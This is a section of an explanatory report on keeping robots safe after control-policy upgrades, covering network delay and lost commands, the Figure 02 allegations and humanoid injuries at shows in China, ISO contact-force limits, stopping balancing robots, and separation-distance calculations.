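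Large policies also need powerful computers that are hard to fit on a mobile robot, so a company may run the policy on a server, which puts a wireless link inside the control loop. Wen and colleagues compared four set-ups for π0.5 on the bowl-and-plate task, with the plate moving at 0.075 m/s. They measured computing times on real processors, assumed typical network delays, and ran the task in simulation with the best settings for each set-up.

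| Where the policy runs | Latency | Success |
|---|---|---|
| On the robot | 73 ms | 84.5% |
| Nearby server, Wi-Fi 7 | 38 ms | 95.0% |
| Shared server, 5G | 43 ms | 82.0% |
| Distant cloud server | 218 ms | 41.5% |

Moving the policy to a nearby server can reduce the average delay, because the server's faster processor can save more time than the network adds. The two nearby servers had almost the same latency, but the shared one performed worse because it limited each robot to five requests a second. The comparison leaves out jitter and lost messages, which are the main reasons to worry about Wi-Fi.

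In their talk *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (2026), Bogle and Corpuz of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid robots, say that their robots run on unreliable Wi-Fi and that movement makes network problems worse. For example, a walking robot may pass behind metal shelves or switch between access points. The talk is about managing fleets over the network and does not report motor control over Wi-Fi, but a policy on a server would face the same interruptions.

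The evidence on jitter from shared servers is more reassuring. *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving* (2026) found that a simulated cloud service coped well with highly variable network delays. Raising the typical delay from 25 to 500 ms did more harm, and robots increasingly ran out of actions. A robot with a block of future actions can keep moving when one message is late, whereas the simulated mass in Ogunwoye and colleagues' experiment followed each target as it arrived. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

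The cloud study drew a new random delay for every request, so long stalls were probably much rarer than on a real network. A fleet can also cause its own congestion. *Network-in-the-Loop at Scale* (2026) puts a simulated 5G network inside robot training because the robots' messages affect the network, and the network's delays affect what the robots do next. If an upgrade makes a hundred robots send sharper camera images to one server, they could all slow down.

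### Lost messages and the fallback stop

According to Franka's *Minimum system and network requirements*, the Franka arm's control interface expects a command every millisecond and discards any that arrive late. If a motion command is missing, the arm keeps its acceleration constant. If a torque command is missing, it repeats the last one. After 20 missing commands in a row, the arm stops. A hand moving at 1 m/s travels about 2 cm in those 20 milliseconds, before it begins to brake.

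Besides network problems, Facebook Research's *Troubleshooting* page also lists a processor that can't calculate the commands in time as a common cause of these stops. An upgrade could therefore stop the arm just by overloading the computer that sends the commands.

How often the arm stops depends on whether losses come in bursts, like the false lidar readings in the MK30 example. If 1% of commands were lost independently, the arm would practically never stop. If 1% were still lost but each loss had a 90% chance of being followed by another, a burst would begin about once a second. About 14% of bursts (0.9¹⁹) would last at least 20 commands, so the arm would stop about every seven seconds.

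A policy trained in simulation without such stops may have trouble when the arm restarts, because the arm may be in an unusual position or holding an object that has slipped. The old plan may also be out of date, and *Physical AI* advises checking the state of the robot and its surroundings with new observations before reusing the plan.

Stopping a robot isn't always safe. *Physical AI* notes that a legged robot may fall if it freezes in mid-stride. It needs a controlled stop that keeps it balanced, and the program for that stop has to run on the robot because the network may be unavailable.

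*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) tested such a stop on a real humanoid. The researchers switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged a network cable and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a stable standing position in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. With so few trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%.

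The study left the full stopping distances and the rate of unnecessary stops to later work. A robot that waits longer before stopping travels further, but one that waits only briefly may stop at every minor interruption. Engineers who upgrade to a slower policy might be tempted to extend the waiting time, and would then need to repeat the stopping tests at the robot's highest speed.

The robot can also switch to a smaller onboard policy when the connection deteriorates, as *TEAR* (2026) recommends. In its simulated tests of remote control by a person, longer delays mainly slowed tasks, while severe message loss also reduced success. But the smaller policy may be less capable, and the switch adds another point where the robot changes from one plan to another. Engineers should test the switch while the robot is moving and carrying something.

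### Tests for late and lost messages

A network emulator sits between the robot and the server and delays or drops messages. *TeleSim* (2025), a hardware-in-the-loop testbed at the University of Warwick, sends real camera video through an emulated network. Its settings range from 100 ms of latency and 0.1% message loss to 1,000 ms and 3%. The control commands travel over a separate cable, so this set-up tests delay and loss in only one direction.

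*Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026) uses 16 emulated network conditions, each with a set delay, jitter, loss rate and bandwidth. Fixed settings make tests easy to repeat, but a constant chance of losing each message rarely produces long bursts of losses. Engineers can get more realistic bursts by sending time-stamped messages between the robot and the server during normal shifts, on the robot's usual routes, then replaying the recorded delays in the laboratory.

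Ogunwoye and colleagues replayed 12 hours of delays recorded in their own laboratory. Recordings like these can miss rare events, such as a failed access point, and they don't include the extra traffic from the new policy.

A simple robot model can also exaggerate how much gradual movement reduces jerk. In Ogunwoye and colleagues' simulation, with varying delays that averaged 200 ms, a mass had 83% less jerk when it moved gradually towards each target instead of jumping to it. In a small follow-up test on a real UR3 arm, with different movements, the reduction was only 3–14%.

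Adding 100 ms to every message on the physical robot would have exposed the oscillation in the averaging methods before an upgrade reached customers. Engineers should also vary the delay between messages and include gaps of more than half a second, long enough for a robot like the one in the chunking experiments to run out of actions. These tests show how the robot responds to a given delay, but not how often that delay will occur in the field.

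**Measuring the slowest calls.** Engineers can learn little about rare delays from average latency. Black and colleagues timed 50 calls, which gave them only a 5% chance of including one of the slowest 1 in 1,000 calls. For a 95% chance, engineers need to time about 3,000 calls, which takes 25 minutes at two calls a second.

If the mobile robot's delays followed a bell curve, the slowest 1 in 1,000 would take at least 160 ms. Real delays often have a longer tail, so engineers should measure this value instead of calculating it from the average.

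In a motor controller that runs 1,000 times a second, a 1-in-1,000 delay happens about once a second. Engineers should therefore look at much rarer delays, such as the slowest one in a million, which occurs about every 17 minutes. They should also record the longest run of late cycles, because 20 late commands in a row stop a Franka arm, while 20 spread over an hour are harmless.

Many processors slow down when they overheat, so a policy that meets its deadlines on a cool processor may miss them once the processor heats up. To test for this, engineers can run the robot under full load, with every camera, log and background program switched on, in its warmest permitted room until the temperatures level off. They should measure delays on the robot's own computer as well as on the server, since image resizing caused most of the mobile robot's jitter.

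This test can still miss the effects of dust in a cooling fan after a year of service. It also covers only the programs installed at the time, so engineers need to repeat it when an update adds another program, even if the policy stays the same.

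## Contact with people in the Figure 02 and Unitree G1 cases

A robot with a late command or a worn joint can injure a person only if they are within reach. Two sets of events in 2025 and 2026 concern such contact. A former safety engineer sued Figure and made allegations about the force of Figure 02, the humanoid that loaded parts at BMW's plant. In China, humanoids at public shows struck children and other bystanders. Unitree, the maker of the G1, made at least some of those robots.

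### The allegations against Figure

Robert Gruendel worked on product safety at Figure from autumn 2024 until the company dismissed him on 2 September 2025. He sued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California on 21 November, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* describes the complaint, in which Gruendel alleges that Figure 02 produced more than twenty times the human pain threshold in impact tests. He also says a malfunctioning robot punched a stainless-steel refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep and narrowly missing an employee. By his account, a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head, and employees stood near the machines without barriers or reliable emergency stops.

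Accounts of the skull-fracture claim differ in how they describe the force. Kalil writes that it was more than enough to fracture an adult's skull, and DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes it as far above the force required. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *The Perils of Accelerationism* reports Gruendel's estimate of more than twice the necessary force, but a chatbot wrote that summary, so the figure needs checking against the complaint.

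Figure denies the allegations. According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, the company replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says that Figure cited a change in business direction when it dismissed him, only weeks after he had received a raise and a good review.

There seems to be no public report of a ruling or settlement as of October 2026, so these claims remain allegations. The suit concerns retaliation and wrongful dismissal, so a court could decide it without determining how hard the robot hits.

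The dispute is relevant to upgrades because a better control policy can lead a company to move the same robot from a factory with trained staff to a kitchen with children, even though its arm can still hit someone just as hard. Kalil reports that Figure sped up its move into homes in early 2025, citing advances in Helix, its policy for controlling the robot from images and instructions.

### The injuries at robot shows

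The best-documented injury happened on 12 November 2025 at the Xiangyang Science and Technology Museum in Hubei, where a humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten class visit. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* reports that an employee was operating the robot by remote control. A museum official said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot incorrectly.

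After a robot kicked out four of a five-year-old girl's teeth, the operating company confirmed that Unitree had made the robot but did not give the model, according to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026) in 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek). The site had no solid barrier, warning line or dedicated attendant. The girl's family asked several times for the operator's qualifications and training records but received none.

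The Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) article *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026) adds that the robot was in a test rehearsal for a show that had not yet opened. The company settled with the family in August 2026. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, attributes the kick to "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior". The local accounts of a remote-controlled rehearsal are better evidence. A remote control of this kind probably starts a stored routine, in which case the operator chose when to start it and the robot's software moved the leg.

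In the more widely shared case, on 1 June 2026, a humanoid in a clown wig performed a roundhouse kick at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, and hit a boy in the abdomen. He was not seriously hurt, but his mother complained that staff reacted slowly. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* identifies the robot as a G1, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* describes this as only likely and notes that nobody has established the cause. Nobody has confirmed whether the robot was being controlled remotely, either.

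In February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 m tall suddenly left its planned path during a show at a shopping centre in Chengdu and moved towards the crowd. China Newsweek reports that it knocked over and bruised an elderly spectator in the front row, and that there was no physical barrier. The robot's model, the reason it left its path and whether anyone was controlling it remotely remain unconfirmed.

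A cordon around the stage does not always protect the audience, since the robot can move too. In Shaanxi in March 2026, a Unitree humanoid was spinning and kicking inside a cordoned-off area when its arm hit a boy in the face, as Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robot’s Dance Demo In China Turns Chaotic* (2026) reports. Shehata's dancing G1 finished its long performance about 1.5 m from where it started, far enough to cross most of a two-metre gap.

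None of these reports links an injury to a recent software change, so the cases can't show that an upgrade caused one. They do show that a new skill can change how a robot moves. A humanoid that has learned martial arts swings a foot at head height several times in every show, which a humanoid that only walks and waves would rarely do.

People's exposure to robots is also growing. China Newsweek cites an estimate that China's robot rental market will grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. Huang Nan, an amusement park manager, told the magazine that anyone who can afford a robot can go into the business. His park bans large, fast movements when the robot interacts with children and clears the crowd before big moves, but he said that these precautions depend on each operator's goodwill.

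### How hard a robot may touch a person

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, sets limits for contact between people and industrial robots that share a workspace. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) incorporated this material into part 2 of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, while part 2 covers the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings. A robot that meets the limits in one job may therefore exceed them in another. These documents don't apply to shows or private homes.

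The force limits depend on whether the person can move away. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps a body part against something and keeps pushing, while in transient contact it strikes a body part that can recoil. For the chest, the limit is 140 N in quasi-static contact and 280 N in transient contact.

The specification turns a force limit into a speed limit by treating the person and the robot as two masses with a spring between them. At the moment of greatest compression, the spring has absorbed all the energy of their relative motion:

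½ μ v² = F² / (2k), so v = F / √(μk)

μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

Here v is the highest permitted relative speed in m/s, F is the force limit in newtons, and k is the stiffness of the body part in newtons per metre. The body part's effective mass, m_H, is the mass that takes part in the collision. The robot's effective mass, m_R, is estimated in the specification as the load plus half the mass of the moving parts. The reduced mass of m_H and m_R is μ.

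The specification gives the chest a stiffness of 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) and an effective mass of 40 kg. If m_R is 10 kg, μ is 8 kg and

v = 280 / √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 m/s

Rearranging the formula gives F = v√(μk), so doubling the speed doubles the force. The next table repeats the calculation for other body parts, using the specification's values and the same 10 kg robot.

| Body part | Effective mass | Stiffness | Quasi-static limit | Transient limit | Highest speed |
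|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 140 N | 280 N | 0.63 m/s |
| Abdomen | 40 kg | 10 N/mm | 110 N | 220 N | 0.78 m/s |
| Hand | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 140 N | 280 N | 1.36 m/s |
| Forehead | 4.4 kg | 150 N/mm | 130 N | None given | None |
| Face | 4.4 kg | 75 N/mm | 65 N | None given | None |

The specification has no transient limit for the head, and so no permitted speed for a kick to the face, because designers should prevent such contact wherever reasonably practicable. If a robot's foot had an effective mass of 3 kg and moved at 3 m/s (both numbers are invented), the formula would give about 1,100 N, or 17 times the face's quasi-static limit. This figure is rough because the spring model is meant for forces near the limits, where tissue still springs back.

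The pressure limits also come from tests on adults, in which researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 100 volunteers until they first felt pain. Pain starts well before injury, which leaves a margin for a healthy worker, but nobody has shown that the same margin protects a five-year-old.

Gruendel's "twenty times" is hard to interpret without knowing which threshold he meant. Twenty times the forehead's 130 N is 2,600 N, which a 10 kg robot would produce at about 3.8 m/s, a plausible speed for a fast swing. Twenty times the chest's transient limit is 5,600 N, which would take an implausible 12.5 m/s. Force also grows with the square root of the test surface's stiffness, so a plate forty times as stiff as a chest would produce more than six times the force at the same speed. Figure could clear up much of the dispute by publishing the speed, the contact area and the test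 surface's stiffness.

An upgraded robot can exceed a contact limit even if it moves no faster than before. Suppose the robot in the chest example has 16 kg of moving parts and carries a 2 kg load, giving an m_R of 10 kg. If a new policy lets the robot carry 10 kg, m_R rises to 18 kg and the permitted speed falls to 0.50 m/s.

A new tool can matter even more, because the specification limits pressure as well as force. The transient pressure limit on the breastbone is 240 N/cm². A corner with an area of 0.5 cm² reaches that limit at 120 N, which reduces the permitted speed in the original example to 0.27 m/s.

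Quick reactions do not help much with the first blow. In the chest example, the force peaks about 28 ms after contact, while the mobile robot with the large policy in the chunking experiments took 139 ms to turn an image into a command. A fast joint controller may react in time to soften the blow, but a policy that slow can only help by moving the limb slowly before contact.

### Why scripted people reveal so little

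A simulator can calculate the speed of every limb and use the formula above to estimate the force of a collision, but predicting who will be standing where is difficult. Scripted figures are usually adult height and walk along a set path. A robot's kick at a height of one metre hits an adult in the abdomen, for which the specification has a limit, but a five-year-old in the face, for which it has none. Adding children to the simulation would reveal this problem.

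People's behaviour around a robot that interests them is harder to script. They lean in for a photograph, reach for something it is holding, or trip over its foot. They may also move towards a robot when something goes wrong. In Shaanxi, handlers rushed in to restrain the robot after its arm had hit the boy. But NDTV reports that when a robot fell at a school sports day in May 2026 and kept kicking, the performers around it backed away. A simulation in which people ignore the robot's condition would miss helpers like the Shaanxi handlers, who come closest when the robot's movements are least predictable.

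People also change their habits as a robot improves. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues staged a fire alarm with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed a guide robot, although half had just watched it navigate badly. This suggests that people can trust a robot more than its past performance justifies, but a single encounter with a slow robot is not direct evidence about people who work beside a humanoid for months.

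A simple calculation shows why this matters for an upgrade:

expected contacts = n · f · q

The expected number of times the robot hits someone is n × f × q, where n is the number of movements, f is the fraction that go wrong, and q is the chance that someone is within reach when one does. Suppose that 1 movement in 1,000 goes wrong and people are within reach 2% of the time. In 10,000 movements, the robot would hit someone 0.2 times on average. Now suppose an upgrade halves the fault rate, but after a few uneventful weeks people stand within reach 10% of the time. The expected number of contacts rises to 0.5, even though the robot is more reliable.

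These numbers are invented. A better robot may also need fewer people to supervise it, which would lower q. A simulation can't be used to predict whether q will rise or fall, because the programmer chooses q. Recordings of real people help in modeling body size and movement, but they show how people behaved around the old policy.

### Stopping a robot that balances

Cutting power is a reasonable way to stop most industrial arms because brakes lock the joints and the base is bolted to the floor. Safety engineers call this a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the machine comes to rest under control before losing power. A humanoid stays standing by constantly correcting its balance, so a category 0 stop makes it fall.

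The fall can be worse than the movement that prompted the stop. Treat a robot of the G1's size, 35 kg and about 1.3 m tall, as a rigid rod that topples about its feet. By conservation of energy, its top moves at

v = √( 3gh(1 − cos θ) )

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, h is the robot's height and θ is its angle from the vertical. At 60 degrees the top is moving at 4.4 m/s. The effective mass at the end of such a rod is a third of the total, or about 12 kg, so the contact formula gives roughly 2,100 N against an adult's chest, more than seven times the limit. Starting from a tilt of 2 degrees, the robot gets there in a little over a second. A real robot with limp joints would fold at the knees and hips, which changes both the speed and the direction of the fall.

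In 2025, ISO began drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. ISO has not yet published it, so manufacturers have to argue that their robots are safe using general machinery rules and standards that mostly assume a machine stays upright when the power goes off.

Agility Robotics' response, from September 2026, is to have the robot kneel. Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass, and a robot resting on its knees and feet can be stable enough to lose power safely. The humanoid that survived the network failures described earlier ended up standing, which is safe only while its motors and balance controller keep working.

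Kneeling also needs power and working joints, at least for a second or two, so it can't help when the battery connection fails. It may not help when the balance controller is the problem. A fast-walking robot has to slow down before it can kneel, and its knees move forward as it kneels, possibly towards the person who triggered the stop. A policy that makes the robot walk faster or carry heavier loads could make an existing kneeling routine unreliable. Engineers therefore need to repeat the stopping tests after such an upgrade, triggering the stop at every phase of the stride while the robot carries its heaviest load.

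### Tests for contact, falls and behaviour

ISO/PAS 5672 (2023) describes how to measure contact forces and pressures. The robot strikes a rig whose sensor is fitted with a spring and padding that imitate a chosen body part, and a pressure-sensitive layer shows where the force concentrates. This test is the most direct check on a contact limit and would show whether Figure 02 exceeded one.

The measured force depends on how the rig is mounted. A rig bolted to a heavy table can't recoil, so μ becomes m_R. This raises the force by only 12% in the chest example, but makes it about four times too high for a hand, which has an effective mass of 0.6 kg. Engineers can correct for this or let the sensor slide.

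Rig tests cover only the collisions that engineers think of. That works for an arm that repeats one path, but a learned policy may take a different path every time. Engineers can search thousands of simulated runs for the fastest movements at each height, then reproduce those on the rig. Rig tests still can't measure how often such a movement will hit a person.

**Instrumented dummies.** A crash-test dummy has joints, so it can show how a blow throws the head back or knocks a person over. Car makers judge head impacts with the head injury criterion:

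HIC = (t₂ − t₁) · a^2.5

Here a is the head's average acceleration between times t₁ and t₂, with acceleration in multiples of gravity and time in seconds. Engineers choose the interval that gives the highest result, often limiting its length to 15 ms. With that limit on the interval, the US maximum for an average-sized adult male dummy is 700.

HIC suits car crashes better than robot kicks. An average of 40 g for 10 ms gives an HIC of about 100, far below the limit of 700. But accelerating a 4.4 kg head that hard takes about 1,700 N, which is 26 times the quasi-static limit for the face. A kick that would knock out a child's teeth could therefore still pass a dummy test. Child-sized dummies with force sensors in the face would be more informative, although dummies can't flinch, turn their heads or put up a hand.

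In a fall test, engineers hang the robot from a slack safety line, cut the power or trip it at different moments, and film where its limbs land. They should leave the policy running in some of the tests, because the robot at the school sports day kept kicking after it fell. They could also easily use these tests to check a simple rule that stops the leg motors once the body is lying flat.

Each fall can damage the robot, so teams will probably run few fall tests. If a robot falls 20 times and lands inside a marked circle every time, the chance that the next fall lands outside it could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Fall tests also can't show whether a bystander will try to catch the robot.

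**Virtual-reality trials.** People wearing headsets can safely walk up to a simulated robot that kicks, falls or stops without warning. Engineers can measure how close they go and whether they step back in time, and can compare an old policy with a new one on the same participants. However, participants know that the robot can't touch them, which may make them bolder than they would be near a real 35 kg robot. Engineers also learn little from a half-hour session about habits that form over months.

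A real robot can perform its full routine behind a solid barrier while staff watch how the public behaves. Before anyone enters, the operators should run the routine many times in an empty hall, film it from above and mark the furthest point that any limb reaches, including drift. They should also make deliberate operator errors, such as starting the kick at the wrong moment or sending the robot forward. The barrier must stand beyond the marked point, with extra distance to allow for delay and sensor error. In Xiangyang, such a rehearsal would have shown that the children were standing too close.

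A barrier stops people from leaning in or grabbing the robot, which is the behaviour engineers most need to see. Supervisors also make people more careful than usual. Counting attempts to cross the barrier can partly substitute for observing contact, but it requires many visitors. If none of 500 visitors tries to cross, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or six people a day in a museum with 1,000 daily visitors.

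## Safe distance from a person as wear, delay and noise add up

Many factories have no barrier around a robot arm, so a sensor has to stop the arm before an approaching worker reaches it. The sensor may be a laser scanner or a light curtain, which is a row of light beams across an opening. Engineers call this method speed and separation monitoring, and ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for the distance it requires between the worker and the arm.

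### The formula and its six terms

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S is the protective separation distance, the shortest distance allowed between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot.

| Term | What it covers | What can increase it |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped | A faster walk, or anything that delays the stop |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | Higher speed, late or lost messages |
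| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | Higher speed, heavier loads, worn brakes |
| C | How far a hand or arm can get past the sensor before it is detected | A long reach, a coarse sensor |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | Sensor noise, dirt on the lens |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | Calibration differences between units |

If the person and the robot approach each other at constant speeds and the robot then brakes evenly, the first three terms are

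S_h = v_h (T_r + T_s)

S_r = v_r T_r

S_s = ½ v_r T_s, where T_s = v_r / a

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot. T_r is the reaction time, from the person's arrival to the start of braking. T_s is the braking time, and a is the deceleration.

Jitter matters because a person may walk in at the worst moment, so T_r has to be the slowest reaction time. A monitor that checks the distance every 0.1 seconds also detects someone who enters just after a check only at the next one, which adds as much as 0.1 seconds to T_r.

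The usual value for v_h is a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, and the safe distance depends heavily on it. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small. With that study's reaction and braking times, using 1.6 m/s would have added 18 cm to the distance. Someone who runs or stumbles towards the robot can exceed even 1.6 m/s.

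For a light curtain, C is 8(d − 14) millimetres, where d is the width in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain with d = 30 mm therefore needs an extra 128 mm of distance.

Hardware variance has little effect through Z_r. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives a typical value of 0.1 mm for this error and treats it as negligible. The half-degree joint offset described earlier would produce a 7 mm error, still small compared with a safe distance of over a metre. Differences in braking between units probably matter more. Z_d covers the sensor's normal measurement error, but no reasonable allowance covers a scanner that fails to detect the person.

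### A worked upgrade

Before the upgrade in this invented example, the arm moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.10 seconds and brakes to a stop in 0.30 seconds, so its deceleration is a = 1.0 / 0.30 = 3.33 m/s². The person walks at 1.6 m/s, and C, Z_d and Z_r add up to 0.30 m.

S = 1.6 × (0.10 + 0.30) + 1.0 × 0.10 + ½ × 1.0 × 0.30 + 0.30

S = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 1.19 m

These braking values are realistic for a small arm. In Rainbow Robotics' *Stopping Time/Distance*, the base joint of the RB5-850E stops in 0.3 seconds over 151 mm.

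The upgrade raises the speed to 1.5 m/s. With the same deceleration, braking takes 1.5 / 3.33 = 0.45 seconds.

S = 1.6 × (0.10 + 0.45) + 1.5 × 0.10 + ½ × 1.5 × 0.45 + 0.30

S = 0.88 + 0.15 + 0.34 + 0.30 = 1.67 m

Now suppose the slowest reaction takes 0.30 seconds, the brakes are 20% weaker and the allowances come to 0.35 m. The deceleration falls to 2.67 m/s², and braking takes 0.5625 seconds.

S = 1.6 × (0.30 + 0.5625) + 1.5 × 0.30 + ½ × 1.5 × 0.5625 + 0.35

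S = 1.38 + 0.45 + 0.42 + 0.35 = 2.60 m

If the company had set the scanner to stop the robot at 1.67 m, the robot could hit the person 0.57 seconds after they crossed that line, while still moving at about 0.78 m/s. The contact limits in the earlier chest example allowed only 0.63 m/s, including the person's own speed.

### Why separate tests miss the total

Slower reactions and weaker brakes both give the person more time to approach, so each increases the distance the person travels (S_h) as well as the distance the robot travels. The table shows how much distance each change adds at 1.5 m/s.

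| Change | Added distance | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction takes 0.30 s | (1.6 + 1.5) × 0.20 = 0.62 m | 2.29 m |
| Brakes are 20% weaker | (1.6 + 0.75) × 0.1125 = 0.26 m | 1.93 m |
| Allowances rise to 0.35 m | 0.05 m | 1.72 m |
| All three | 0.93 m | 2.60 m |

A scanner set to 2.30 m would pass a separate test of each change, but that distance would be 30 cm too short if all three occurred together.

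At a fixed speed, engineers can measure the extra distance needed for wear, delay and noise separately, then add the three together. But they can't reuse distances measured before the upgrade, because a faster robot travels further during any extra reaction time and takes longer to brake. At 1.0 m/s, the same three changes add only 0.73 m. Adding this to the 1.67 m needed for the faster mode gives 2.40 m, which is 20 cm too little.

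The factor that adds most to the required distance depends on the robot. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives another hypothetical case, in which the distance rises from 1.90 to 2.86 m. Weaker braking accounts for 0.70 m of the increase and a slower reaction for 0.16 m. In the upgrade above, the slower reaction contributes two thirds of the increase, so a company that checked only its brakes would miss most of the problem.

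### A safety monitor separate from the policy

Yang and colleagues include the policy's computing time in the reaction time, T_r. In their example, with the robot moving at 1.0 m/s, every extra 100 ms adds 26 cm to the required distance. A company that installed a larger, slower policy would need more floor space.

Safety engineers usually reply that the policy should have no part in stopping the robot. A certified scanner detects the person, a certified controller triggers the stop, and the brakes act regardless of what the policy commands. The policy can then take a full second to calculate its next movement without affecting T_r.

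This is a strong reply for an industrial arm, as long as the monitor has its own sensors and can override every command. The monitor also has to enforce a speed limit, because the formula is valid only if the robot doesn't accelerate while the monitor reacts. If the policy can make the robot speed up from 1.0 to 1.5 m/s, a distance calculated for 1.0 m/s is too short.

The separation between the monitor and the policy is weaker when they share parts. Yang and colleagues describe a software filter that replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. If the filter gets the person's position from the policy's vision system, that system's delay is again part of T_r, and one bad camera can cause errors in both the filter and the policy. A monitor with its own neural network also needs time to run it. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot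 Safety Framework*, the reaction terms have to include worst-case computing times and the effects of hardware faults.

Even with a fully separate monitor, the safe distance formula still includes the delays of the monitor's own sensors and network, the brakes, and the person's behaviour. In the worked upgrade, the slow reaction could come from the monitor's wireless link, and then a faster policy would not help.

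Even with certified safety equipment, a humanoid can still depend on its walking policy to stop safely. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, the Siemens study that tested network failures, put a certified light curtain and controller around a Unitree G1. The robot had to keep its balance to stop, so the walking policy still carried out the last step of the stop.

| Stage | Time |
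|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller completes a cycle | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms, with a cut-off at 192 ms |
| Robot's computer processes the message | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced stop | 300–1,000 ms |

The study gives a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, but the slowest values add up to that only if the wireless message takes its usual 39 ms. If the message takes 192 ms, the limit after which the robot stops on its own, the total is 1.27 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.0 m in that time, and the robot's workspace measured 3 by 1.5 m. The robot may also be walking towards the person.

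The last stage is long partly because a humanoid with one foot in the air has to put it down before it can stand still, and braking harder doesn't solve this. A new walking policy could therefore change the required distance even if every certified component stayed the same.

### When the worst case is too cautious

Adding up every worst case can make the safe distance so large that the robot is useless. If the factory has room for a safe distance of only 1.67 m, the worn arm in the worked example must slow to 0.80 m/s, which is slower than before the upgrade. A circular safety zone with a radius of 2.60 m covers 21 m², compared with 4.4 m² for the original radius of 1.19 m.

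Allowing for component failures increases the safe distance further. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance When Safeguard is Open* tells users who want to allow for a single failure to add 500 ms to the stopping time and to assume that each joint keeps moving until it hits its mechanical stop. The person's movement during those 500 ms alone adds 0.80 m.

A larger zone also causes more stops, some of which wear the brakes. Workers may be tempted to bypass a scanner that keeps stopping the robot for no obvious reason.

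Engineers can treat the additions as independent random errors instead of assuming that all the worst values coincide. They then add the squares and take the square root:

√(0.62² + 0.26² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.68 m

This gives a distance of 2.34 m instead of 2.60 m. The shortcut is valid only if the causes are independent, but a long, hot shift could both slow the monitor's processor and weaken the brakes. Engineers should use the shorter distance only if they have measurements from such shifts.

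Adjusting the distance to the robot's actual speed is usually a better way to recover lost production. With the same weak brakes and slow reaction, the required distance falls from 2.60 m at 1.5 m/s to 1.33 m at 0.5 m/s. The robot can therefore slow down as someone approaches and speed up when they leave.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a system that recalculated the distance every 0.1 seconds and surrounded each part of the arm with a sphere that grew as the arm sped up. Production took 11% longer than it would have without any safety interventions, but the system was more efficient than a conventional one that adjusted the robot's speed by distance. The 11% applies to one workplace, and the delay would be greater if people came near more often or the brakes were weaker.

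In *An experimental evaluation of robot stopping approaches for improving fluency*, 27 volunteers repeatedly walked into the workspace of a Franka arm. Adjusting the safety zones during the task made the shared work more fluent. The volunteers followed assigned paths, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who behave unexpectedly.

Better predictions of the person's movement can also prevent unnecessary stops. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that standard monitors stop too often because they assume a constant walking speed. Their method also uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the person will get while the robot stops. They tested two versions in simulation and on a UR10e arm. One mostly slowed the robot instead of steering it around the person, which reduced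 the average deviation from its path by 63% compared with the other.

Acceleration is hard to calculate from noisy position readings. If an engineer uses three readings taken 0.1 seconds apart, each with an independent error of typically 1 cm, the result is typically off by about 2.4 m/s². Filtering reduces the error but adds delay, so the monitor might react later.

Companies can also base the safety zone on where people go. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a method that tracks people in the workspace, maps where they spend time, and uses the maps to propose a new layout of safety zones. The company would need new maps after an upgrade, because people's habits may change.

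### Measuring the stop

The formula needs no simulator, but it does need measured reaction and braking times.

Yaskawa's *Stopping Angle And Time At The Emergency Stop* gives average values for stops that cut the power, so some stops will take longer. According to the manual, brake wear depends on how the robot is used and how often these stops occur, and the stopping distance should be checked once a year. A company should also check it before an upgrade that raises the speed or load.

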